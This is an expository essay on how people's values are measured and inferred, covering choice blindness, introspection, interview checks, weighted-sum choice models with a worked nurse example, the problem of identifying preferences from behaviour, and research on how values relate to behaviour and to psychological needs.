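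This explanation is hardly more reassuring for a values interview. Of the ten people who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen while knowing they had chosen the other one. They were going along with what they took to be the task. A respondent who is asked "So self-esteem is what really matters to you?" may also go along with the suggestion and explain it fluently.

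Some of the larger claims about choice blindness also have weaker support. False answers appeared to shift people's voting intentions in Sweden, but Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. People there were less confident about the altered answers, even when they had not detected the change. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62% of the responses from people who missed a swap were consistent with their original preference, while 20% implied that it had really changed.

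People also seem harder to fool about things they know or care about. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites two studies. In one, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. In the other, people noticed nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. This matches Fischhoff's expectation that people have settled answers on familiar subjects. For example, it would be much harder to persuade a father that he had just said his daughter's health didn't matter to him.

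### Values that people have never had to defend

Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed in 1998 that many values are truisms, beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. People rarely hear arguments against equality or honesty, so they have had little need to collect arguments for them. Maio and Olson tested this by asking some people to write down their reasons for holding certain values and then rate how important the values were. Writing reasons changed the ratings in more than one experiment, but not when people already had supporting arguments to draw on.

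These people may have been repeating slogans, and had second thoughts when they looked for reasons to support them. Or they may have valued equality for its own sake, so they had no further purpose to report, and took their lack of an argument as a sign that they cared less than they had thought. The change in the ratings fits both explanations. A researcher could test them by asking people to rate the value again a month later, without asking for reasons. If the ratings returned to their original level, the request for reasons had probably changed people's answers without changing the value.

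Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, found a similar effect on tastes. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Their ratings correlated with expert tasters' rankings at 0.55 on average when they simply rated the jams, but at only 0.11 when they first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Wilson and Schooler thought that people fix on reasons that are easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then adjust their preferences to fit.

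A student can disagree with the experts and still be right about what she likes, so the jam study alone doesn't show that analysis led people away from their own tastes. Wilson and other colleagues came closer to showing this in 1993, when they let students choose a poster to take home. Students who had analysed their reasons chose different posters from those who hadn't, and were less satisfied with them a few weeks later.

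A laddering interviewer asks for reasons over and over, for an hour or more, so the method could easily have the same effect. "Convenience" is easier to say than whatever a person likes about an old kitchen table, and once she has said it, the rest of the ladder builds on that answer.

### When the reasons run out

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues studied what people do when an interviewer rebuts each of their reasons for a moral judgement. In an unpublished study from 2000, they told students about an adult brother and sister who have sex once. The siblings use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned deformed children or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many dropped the reason but kept the judgement, and some said they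 just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding".

Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that most of these people still had reasons. Even after the interviewer's reminder, many did not believe that the brother and sister would come to no harm. Others thought that incest was wrong in itself, and considered that reason enough. Once Royzman's team excluded both groups, hardly anyone remaining seemed truly dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since reproduced the effect, and found that many people who accept a written principle don't mention it themselves or apply it consistently. Agreeing with a reason that someone else supplies is therefore not much evidence that one was already relying on it.

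Some of these students didn't accept the story, as happened with Nozick's experience machine. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which raises the question of what counts as a final answer. Haidt's interviewer treated "it's just wrong" as a failure to answer. Yet Hume's man also had no reason for hating pain, and nobody would call his hatred confused. Anyone who values something for its own sake must run out of further purposes to give. We still need to explain why some people find this embarrassing and others find it natural.

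Suppose a man refuses to sell his grandfather's watch. He says he needs it to tell the time, but he always carries a phone. He says it is worth a lot, and the buyer offers twice its price. He says his family would mind, then admits they would never know. He still refuses. This exchange is in effect a screening-off test, which takes the effects of keeping the watch one at a time. He gave up each reason without wanting the watch any less, so none of them can have been his main reason for keeping it.

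He may value the watch for its own sake, or he may be afraid of regretting the sale and not have thought to say so. His reaction to running out of reasons gives some indication of which. If he keeps searching and seems troubled, he probably thinks there is a further reason he hasn't found. If he finds the question odd, and says "because it was my grandfather's" as though that settled it, he has more likely reached something he values for its own sake. In either case, it would help to test for regret by asking whether he would sell if he knew he would forget the watch by the next morning.

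Running out of reasons is a failure only when someone has claimed that there is a further reason, so a person who never claimed that something was good for anything else owes no explanation for valuing it. A campaigner does owe one if they say that a chemical is wicked because it poisons children, learn that it is harmless and still want to ban it.

### How stable reported values are

People's answers to values questionnaires mostly stay the same from one occasion to the next, whereas they should change if people made up their values for each interviewer. Rokeach had people rank the values in his survey twice, several weeks apart. A typical person's two rankings correlated at nearly 0.8 for the terminal values and about 0.7 for the instrumental values.

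People may still remember some of their first answers after a few weeks, so longer studies are more convincing. Taciano Milfont and colleagues followed several thousand New Zealand adults for three years and reported in 2016 that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. For example, those who cared more than others about tradition at the start usually still did at the end.

Real change and careless or ambiguous answers both lower the correlation between people's scores on a values questionnaire at two different times. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 over two weeks, when values have hardly had time to change, and 0.6 over ten years. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, a rough estimate of how stable the values themselves were over the ten years. This estimate covers only people's positions relative to each other. If everyone in the study came to care much more about security,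 the correlation could still be perfect.

People can misremember their earlier views, so asking them whether they have always held a value is no substitute for following them over time. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion, which led many of them to change their minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people reported their new opinion as their old one. Similarly, someone who sincerely tells an interviewer that family has always come first may have felt differently five years ago.

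Reports from people who know the respondent provide a separate check on self-reports. Henrik Dobewall and colleagues found in 2014 that Estonians' ratings of their own values agreed substantially with ratings by someone who knew them well. This agreement is hard to explain if people invent their values while filling in the form. However, a wife may believe that her husband values honesty mainly because he keeps saying so. Her report is stronger evidence if she can describe a time when he was honest to his own disadvantage.

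These results are compatible with choice blindness. On questionnaires, people rate how much they care about broad values such as security or tradition, which have been familiar to them all their lives. In the park survey, they mostly had to take a side where two such values conflict. A person's broad priorities could stay much the same for years even if their position on surveillance changes from one week to the next.

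A value can be stable without being intrinsic. Someone who treats honesty as a truism may rate it highly all her life just because she keeps hearing people praise it.

### Checks for an interviewer

Suppose an interviewer asks Hanna why she sings in a choir. She says she likes the company, that she likes it because the others rely on her, and that she simply wants people to need her. The evidence that people sometimes invent reasons suggests several ways to check her answer.

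The interviewer should ask Hanna to rate how much she cares about the choir, and anything else on her mind, before asking for any reasons. If her ratings drop after an hour of "why" questions, the earlier ones show how much she cared before the questions could influence her.

A second interview a month later should start from scratch. If the interviewer opens by reading out "wanting people to need you", Hanna may accept and defend it whether or not it is true. Reading her answers back can help at the end if the interviewer warns her that the summary contains mistakes and asks her to find them. The people who let wrong pictures pass often did so because they thought they were supposed to, and the warning would remove that reason.

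It also helps to start from unrelated preferences, such as why Hanna turned down a promotion and why she keeps a large garden. If all three ladders end in the same answer, the strength of that evidence depends on how common the answer is. If half of all people say "family" wherever an interview begins, someone who was only giving the expected answer would say it all three times in one case out of eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If only one person in 20 ends a ladder with being needed, the same answer would come up three times by chance in one case out of 8,000. Hanna's answers aren't fully independent, since she may remember the first, but repeating an unusual answer is still far better evidence than repeating a popular one.

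A negative question can bring out something the positive one missed. The interviewer might ask Hanna what would be so bad about nobody needing her. If she says that people would stop visiting, the chain continues, and she may want to be needed only so that she is not alone. The interviewer could also ask her, on another day, how far she agrees that she would be content if nobody depended on her. People who agree with almost any statement that sounds reasonable would agree with this one too.

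Finally, the interviewer can compare Hanna's answers with choices she has already made, preferably ones she made before anyone asked about her values. Suppose the choir once needed someone to do its accounts, a dull job that everyone would have relied on, and Hanna let another member take it. She might have refused because she hates arithmetic. But if she has repeatedly turned down jobs that people needed her to do, and always joins the other singers when they go out, she probably wants their company more than she wants to be needed.

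## How well a few values explain and predict what people do

An interviewer who checks Hanna's answers against her past choices assumes that people's values affect their choices in some regular way. In the simplest model, a person scores each option on a few values and multiplies each score by a weight, which is how much she cares about that value. She adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

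The model adds values together because most actions serve some of them and harm others. In an example from the European Social Survey (2023), going to church might promote tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but go against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Whether someone goes would then depend on which group of values matters more to her.

### One choice with three values

Suppose Marta, a nurse, can take a job at a city hospital, take one at a clinic in her parents' village, or stay where she is. She values time with her family, achievement and pleasure, each for its own sake. Her weights are in brackets, and she scores each job from 0 to 10:

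| | Family (0.5) | Achievement (0.3) | Pleasure (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 3 | 9 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Village clinic | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Present job | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.9 |

The clinic's total is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.2, which is the highest, so she goes to the village. This is Yudkowsky's model of choice, except that it leaves out uncertainty and divides each outcome's utility into parts. Multiplying all three weights by ten would not change any of her choices, so only their ratios matter.

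The model makes four assumptions about Marta:

- Her weights stay fixed from one choice to the next. In reality, if she saw her parents every day, she might care less about seeing even more of them.
- Her values are independent, so an extra point of achievement adds 0.3 to the total whatever the other scores are. But success might matter less to her if she had nobody to share it with.
- Her beliefs are correct, so the scores describe what each job would really be like.
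- She always chooses the highest total, and never decides from habit, in haste or by mistake.

### Different values behind the same choice

Someone who knows only that Marta took the clinic job can't work out her weights. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Weights for family, achievement and pleasure | Hospital total | Clinic total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares most about her family | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
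| She cares most about achievement, but wrongly scores the hospital 3 for achievement and the clinic 7 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| She cares most about achievement and knows the facts, but accepted the first offer that arrived | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.0 |

Different values, combined with different beliefs or errors, can lead to the same choice, so the evidence does not single out one explanation. Researchers call this an identification problem.

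More observations can help show why Marta chose the clinic. Suppose a friend tells her that nurses at the hospital do demanding work and get much more responsibility. If a false belief led her to the clinic, she should now prefer the hospital, but if she cares most about her family, she should stay at the clinic. If she takes the first offer she gets, she should choose the hospital when its offer comes first.

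However, each test relies on an assumption about the rest of Marta's thinking. She might stay at the clinic because she cares most about her family, or because she cares most about achievement and doesn't believe her friend. An observer could also test whether she believes her friend, but would need another assumption to interpret the result.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and argue that choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to work out what someone values.

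They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The "reward function" specifies how much she values each action in each situation. The "planner" turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her biases and errors. They assume the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add no information.

Even then, her behaviour is compatible with any set of values, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the person values. With such a planner, Marta would go to the clinic whether she valued her family, money or counting blades of grass.

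That planner seems contrived, so we might hope to exclude it by looking for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Marta values nothing, and follows a fixed list of what to do in each situation.
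- She values doing exactly what she does, and always does what she values most.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and always does what she hates most.

Any complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Marta's behaviour. These three explanations contain almost nothing else, so no other complete explanation can be much shorter. A sensible explanation would also have to specify where she makes mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but they offer that claim as a conjecture because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation.

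Simplicity also does not distinguish a person's values from their exact opposites. Suppose Marta's weights are −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and she always chooses the lowest total. The totals are now −5.4 for the hospital, −6.2 for the clinic and −4.9 for her present job, so she still goes to the clinic. This perverse Marta takes hardly any more words to describe than the ordinary one.

If Marta keeps moving closer to her family, people will assume that she likes them, rather than that she dislikes them and keeps moving closer by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge one another's motives must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

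One such assumption, common in economics, is that people choose what they prefer. A weaker version allows for random errors but assumes that people are more likely to choose better options. In the usual form, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its total. Marta would then choose the clinic 58% of the time, the hospital 26% and her present job 16%. A researcher who saw many of her choices could look for the weights that make them most probable.

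This method goes wrong when people keep making the same mistake, because it treats errors as random. If a man gambles every payday and regrets it every time, we will conclude from this method that he values gambling highly. We could instead assume that sincere regret is usually a sign of a mistake, which would make his gambling weaker evidence that he values it.

Asking people about their values does not avoid the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour. An interviewer who believes Marta when she says she moved for her family assumes, often reasonably, that she is sincere and knows her own reasons. The result shows that anyone who infers values from behaviour relies partly on a prior view of how people think, but not that people's values are unknowable.

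### Learning the weights by computer

Computer scientists have recently used weighted sums to represent people's values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns both the scores, which measure how well different courses of action serve each value, and the weights, which measure how much a particular agent cares about each value. The method learns from examples of behaviour and from comparisons that rank one course of action above another.

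Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations, not on people. One simulated firefighters, and the other simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network inspired by Shanghai's. The drivers' values were correlated, which made it harder to learn the weight of each value. The same problem would arise with Marta if the jobs near her family were also the most pleasant ones, because her choices would not show whether she cared about being near her family or about having pleasant work.

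The simulated agents weigh a few values because the researchers designed them to, so the tests cannot show that people do the same. Like a questionnaire, the method starts with a list of values, so it could not reveal any missing from that list.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, from values to behaviour, in *Bridging Values and Behavior*. They gave a simulated household agent fixed weights on seven values adapted from Schwartz's ten. A language model proposed goals that would serve these values, and a planning program found the actions needed to achieve those goals. The agent behaved coherently over long periods without anyone telling it what to do.

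Which values belong on a short list depends heavily on the setting. Zhang and colleagues left out power, tradition and universalism because they saw no natural role for them in the daily life of one agent alone in a house. They also split security into physical wellness and an orderly home, because eating helps with the first but not the second.

They also found that fixed weights were not enough. An agent that gets the same credit for every act of cleaning might clean a spotless table forever, so they gave it less credit for repeating similar actions. They also made the value of an action depend on the circumstances, so that an agent in a dark room gets credit for reading only if it has first turned on the light. A model of people's choices would presumably need at least as many additions.

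### How strongly values and behaviour go together

Psychologists have tested whether values are linked to behaviour, mostly by asking whether people who rate a value highly also do more of the things that express it. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

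*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) describes these relationships as "usually weak to moderate" across the research as a whole. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, Euh and colleagues, 2024) gives an indication of their size. It analysed four sets of data covering 176,216 people in 78 countries, mostly from two rounds of the World Values Survey, which included short portraits based on Schwartz's theory. The researchers averaged the answers into two scores, one for values focused on oneself, such as power and pleasure, and one for values focused on others, such as benevolence and conformity.

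Respondents also rated how justifiable they found acts such as cheating on taxes or a man beating his wife. People whose other-focused values were one standard deviation stronger were about 0.2 standard deviations less accepting of such acts. The same difference in self-focused values went with slightly more acceptance, by 0.13 standard deviations in the first round of the survey and 0.08 in the second. Each figure holds the other kind of value constant.

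Besides these attitudes, the survey asked about some behaviour. In the first round, about 10% of people were active members of an environmental or charitable organisation. The researchers' model implies that someone with average values in a typical country had about a 7% chance of being one, compared with about 9% for someone whose other-focused values were one standard deviation higher. The effect is small, but it was in the same direction in every country in that round and in 88% of countries in the next.

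Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues also gave 572 Americans a much wider range of questionnaires about values, personality and motives. A self-focused outlook had an average association of only 0.08 with antisocial behaviour and 0.08 with helpful behaviour. An other-focused outlook had an average association of −0.19 with antisocial behaviour.

A correlation of 0.2 means that a value accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's behaviour. That is too little to predict what one person will do on a given occasion, but there are reasons to think such figures understate the link.

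Short questionnaires measure values imprecisely, which lowers the correlations between values and other measures. The value scores in the World Values Survey had reliabilities between 0.61 and 0.76, where 1 would mean no random error. If a value score with a reliability of 0.61 correlates at 0.2 with a measure whose reliability is 0.80, the correlation without random error would be about 0.29 (0.2 ÷ √(0.61 × 0.80)).

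A value may predict a pattern of behaviour better than any single act, because chance events that stop someone from visiting a sick friend or giving blood on a given day largely cancel out over many acts. Suppose benevolence correlates at 0.2 with each of ten kinds of helping, and these correlate at 0.15 with one another. Benevolence would then correlate with the average of the ten at 0.2 × √10 ÷ √(1 + 9 × 0.15), or about 0.41.

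Personality traits are not much better at predicting single activities. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that correlated personality traits with 200 everyday activities. Even for the ten activities most closely related to each trait, the average correlation ranged from 0.18 for emotional stability to 0.36 for extraversion.

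But the published correlations may also be too high, because most studies ask people to report their own behaviour, as *New Approaches in Exploring Value-Behavior Relations* points out. A man who likes to think of himself as generous may exaggerate both how much he values helping and how often he helps. His two answers would agree even if he rarely helped anyone.

### Norms, habits and situations

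Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values predict behaviour better than others. Most people keep their promises to friends, including those who don't care much about being reliable, because breaking a promise has unpleasant consequences. Ratings of benevolence are therefore poor predictors of who will keep a promise. Hardly anyone feels obliged to go parachuting, so the people who do it mostly want excitement.

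If norms are responsible, benevolence could strongly affect behaviour and still correlate with it only weakly. But the evidence for this explanation is mixed. Schwartz and other colleagues reported in 2017 that, across four countries, values were no more closely related to behaviour when the behaviour was rarer or the value was less important to people. Norms are commonly assumed to weaken the link between values and behaviour, but they questioned when that assumption holds.

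Lee and colleagues, who include Schwartz, later did find that small differences in a value's importance went with larger differences in behaviour among people who rated the value highly. Its exact importance hardly mattered among those who rated it low. The pattern also appeared for behaviour that circumstances strongly constrain, such as the share of people's spending that went on clothes and shoes. The two studies used different samples and methods, so it is unclear why their results differ. If Lee and colleagues are right, a person's few most important values may predict her behaviour much better than her other values do.

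A correlation can also be low when values matter a great deal to individuals. Skimina and colleagues describe an argument by Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and others that people can do the same thing because of opposite values. One student volunteers at a shelter because she cares about the people there, and another because it will impress employers. If both kinds of student are common, neither benevolence nor achievement will correlate much with volunteering, even though every volunteer acted on one of these values.

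Skimina and colleagues looked more closely at individual actions by contacting 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, they asked what the person had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important nine values had been during it. Across 9,416 acts, they found meaningful links between values and everyday activities. But people may have inferred the value from the activity. Someone who has just been to church could easily say that tradition mattered to her, even if she went only to hear her son sing.

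Habits also weaken the link between values and behavior. In diary studies published in 2002, Wendy Wood and her colleagues had people record every hour what they were doing and thinking. People were often thinking about something else while doing things they did almost every day in the same place. Their values may have shaped a habit years ago, but the habit may persist even if those values change.

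The situation can matter more than a person's values. In 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk, past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who thought they were late. Some were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stopped to help an injured stranger, but this made no clear difference.

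The students in a hurry may have valued helping as much as the others. Some might not have looked closely enough to see that the man needed help, and others might have felt obliged to the people waiting for them. In the weighted-sum model, being late changes the scores of the options, or the beliefs behind them, without changing the weights. Skimina and colleagues similarly distinguish how important a value is to someone in general from how important it is at a given moment. Someone who values benevolence highly may still act on it only when something in the situation brings it to mind.

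The links between values and social attitudes also depend on where people live, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, a summary of a meta-analysis. *Perceived significant others' values* calls the link between values and reported behaviour "far from stable". A model of Marta that worked in one country might therefore need different scores, or even different weights, after she emigrated.

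### Three needs instead of a list of values

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan take a different approach to finding a short list. Their self-determination theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs:

- autonomy, which means acting willingly, in ways one endorses
- competence, which means being able to do things well
- relatedness, which means feeling close to other people

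According to the theory, people do well when they meet the three needs and badly when something frustrates those needs. It doesn't claim that the needs are what people say they want most. Researchers therefore test the list by how meeting or frustrating the needs affects well-being, whereas they test a list of values by how people rate, rank or choose things.

In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and his colleagues compared ten candidate needs: Deci and Ryan's three, plus self-esteem, security, pleasure, physical health, meaning, popularity and money. They asked students to describe the most satisfying event of a recent period and rate how much they had felt each of the ten during it. They also measured how good the students had felt.

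Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem were consistently the top four, both in how strongly people had felt them and in how closely they went with good feelings. Money and popularity came near the bottom. Students in the United States and South Korea gave broadly similar answers, although self-esteem came first for the Americans and relatedness for the Koreans. When the researchers asked about unsatisfying events instead, a lack of security also mattered.

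These results support Deci and Ryan's three needs more strongly than they support the claim that there are only three. The ratings don't establish that self-esteem results from meeting the other needs, though defenders of the theory can argue that it does. Security may seem unimportant in happy memories because people notice it only when they lose it. The method also relies on people's memories of single events, and an event can be satisfying without doing them any lasting good.

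Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested the theory in 2015 with 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Each of the three needs contributed separately to well-being, and the effects were about the same in all four countries. Louis Tay and Ed Diener (2011) used survey data from 123 countries and a longer list of needs, which included food and shelter, safety and respect. In every region, people whose needs were met reported higher well-being. Food, shelter and other basics mattered most for how people judged their lives overall, while pleasant feelings depended most on social support and respect. Both studies are good evidence that some needs are widely shared, though people who already feel well may be more likely to report that their needs are met.

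Chen's team also asked how strongly people wanted each need met. Those who didn't particularly want relatedness or autonomy seemed to benefit from having that need met as much as those who did. This is the clearest evidence that a need is not a value. If people had to value relatedness to benefit from it, those who cared less about it should have benefited less.

People can also value something and get it without being better off. In 2009, Christopher Niemiec, Ryan and Deci reported on 147 recent graduates they had followed for a year. The graduates' values helped predict what they achieved. Those who cared more about money, fame or looks made more progress towards them, and the same was true of relationships, personal growth and helping the community. But only progress towards the second group of goals was associated with better psychological health.

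A list of needs and a list of values therefore explain different things. Suppose the hospital job would meet Marta's need for competence and the clinic job would meet her need for relatedness. Self-determination theory predicts that she will suffer in either job if it leaves the other need unmet, but it doesn't predict which job she will take. An unmet need could influence her choice if it made her unhappy and she looked for a way out. A need might also, like an innate drive, help explain why she came to value her family.

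### Summary, prediction and cause

A model with a few values can summarise what someone has done, predict what she will do next, or describe what causes her actions. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Summarising past decisions is the easiest, because the researcher already knows what the person chose. Suppose a researcher records 20 of Marta's decisions and finds weights on seven values that fit 18 of them. This good fit is not surprising, because the researcher could adjust seven weights and had some freedom in scoring the options. The weights may partly reflect accidents, such as a week when Marta was ill.

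To test whether the seven values predict Marta's decisions, the researcher would have to fix the weights and the scoring method before applying them to 20 new decisions. Even if the model got 12 right, it would still need to beat a simpler rule, such as guessing that Marta will do whatever she did last time. If that rule got 15 right, the seven values might still be a fair summary of her past decisions, but they would predict new ones less accurately than her habits.

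Values predict behaviour to some extent. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) compared the values of between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults with their behaviour one and two years later. Highly important values correlated with later behaviour significantly more strongly than less important ones did. The pattern also held for donations to charity among people who valued tradition or universalism. This is better evidence than answers given on a single day, because people could not adjust their earlier ratings to fit their later behaviour. But a long-standing habit, such as giving to the same charity for ten years, could produce the same correlation even if values no longer influenced the behaviour.

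An accurate prediction may not identify the cause. One researcher may think Marta cares most about her family, while another thinks she underestimates the hospital. Both will predict that she stays in the village, and their predictions will differ only if someone corrects her belief about the hospital. Testing a claim about causes usually requires changing something, as Anders did when he found another way to learn about the world and then checked whether he still read internet news.

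Behaviour can also influence values. *Children's personal values and their behavior in the classroom* (2025) followed primary school pupils, whose teachers rated their behaviour, and found that values and behaviour influenced each other. A child who often helps her classmates may come to see helping as important to her. A correlation between values and behaviour may therefore partly reflect the effect of behaviour on values.

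Experiments that try to change a value provide more direct evidence. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv (2014) had one group of students do exercises about the importance of helping others, and a comparison group do exercises about how personality can change. The first group came to rate benevolence as more important, and in one experiment was also more willing to volunteer. This suggests that values can affect behaviour, although the exercises may have made volunteering more appealing in some other way.

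Testing whether Marta's three weights describe what moves her would take a similar experiment. If her parents left the village, the clinic's family score would fall from 8 to perhaps 2 and its total from 6.2 to 3.2, and the model predicts that she would leave for the hospital. If she stayed, it might be from habit, or because she had come to value the village itself, a fourth value that the model leaves out.
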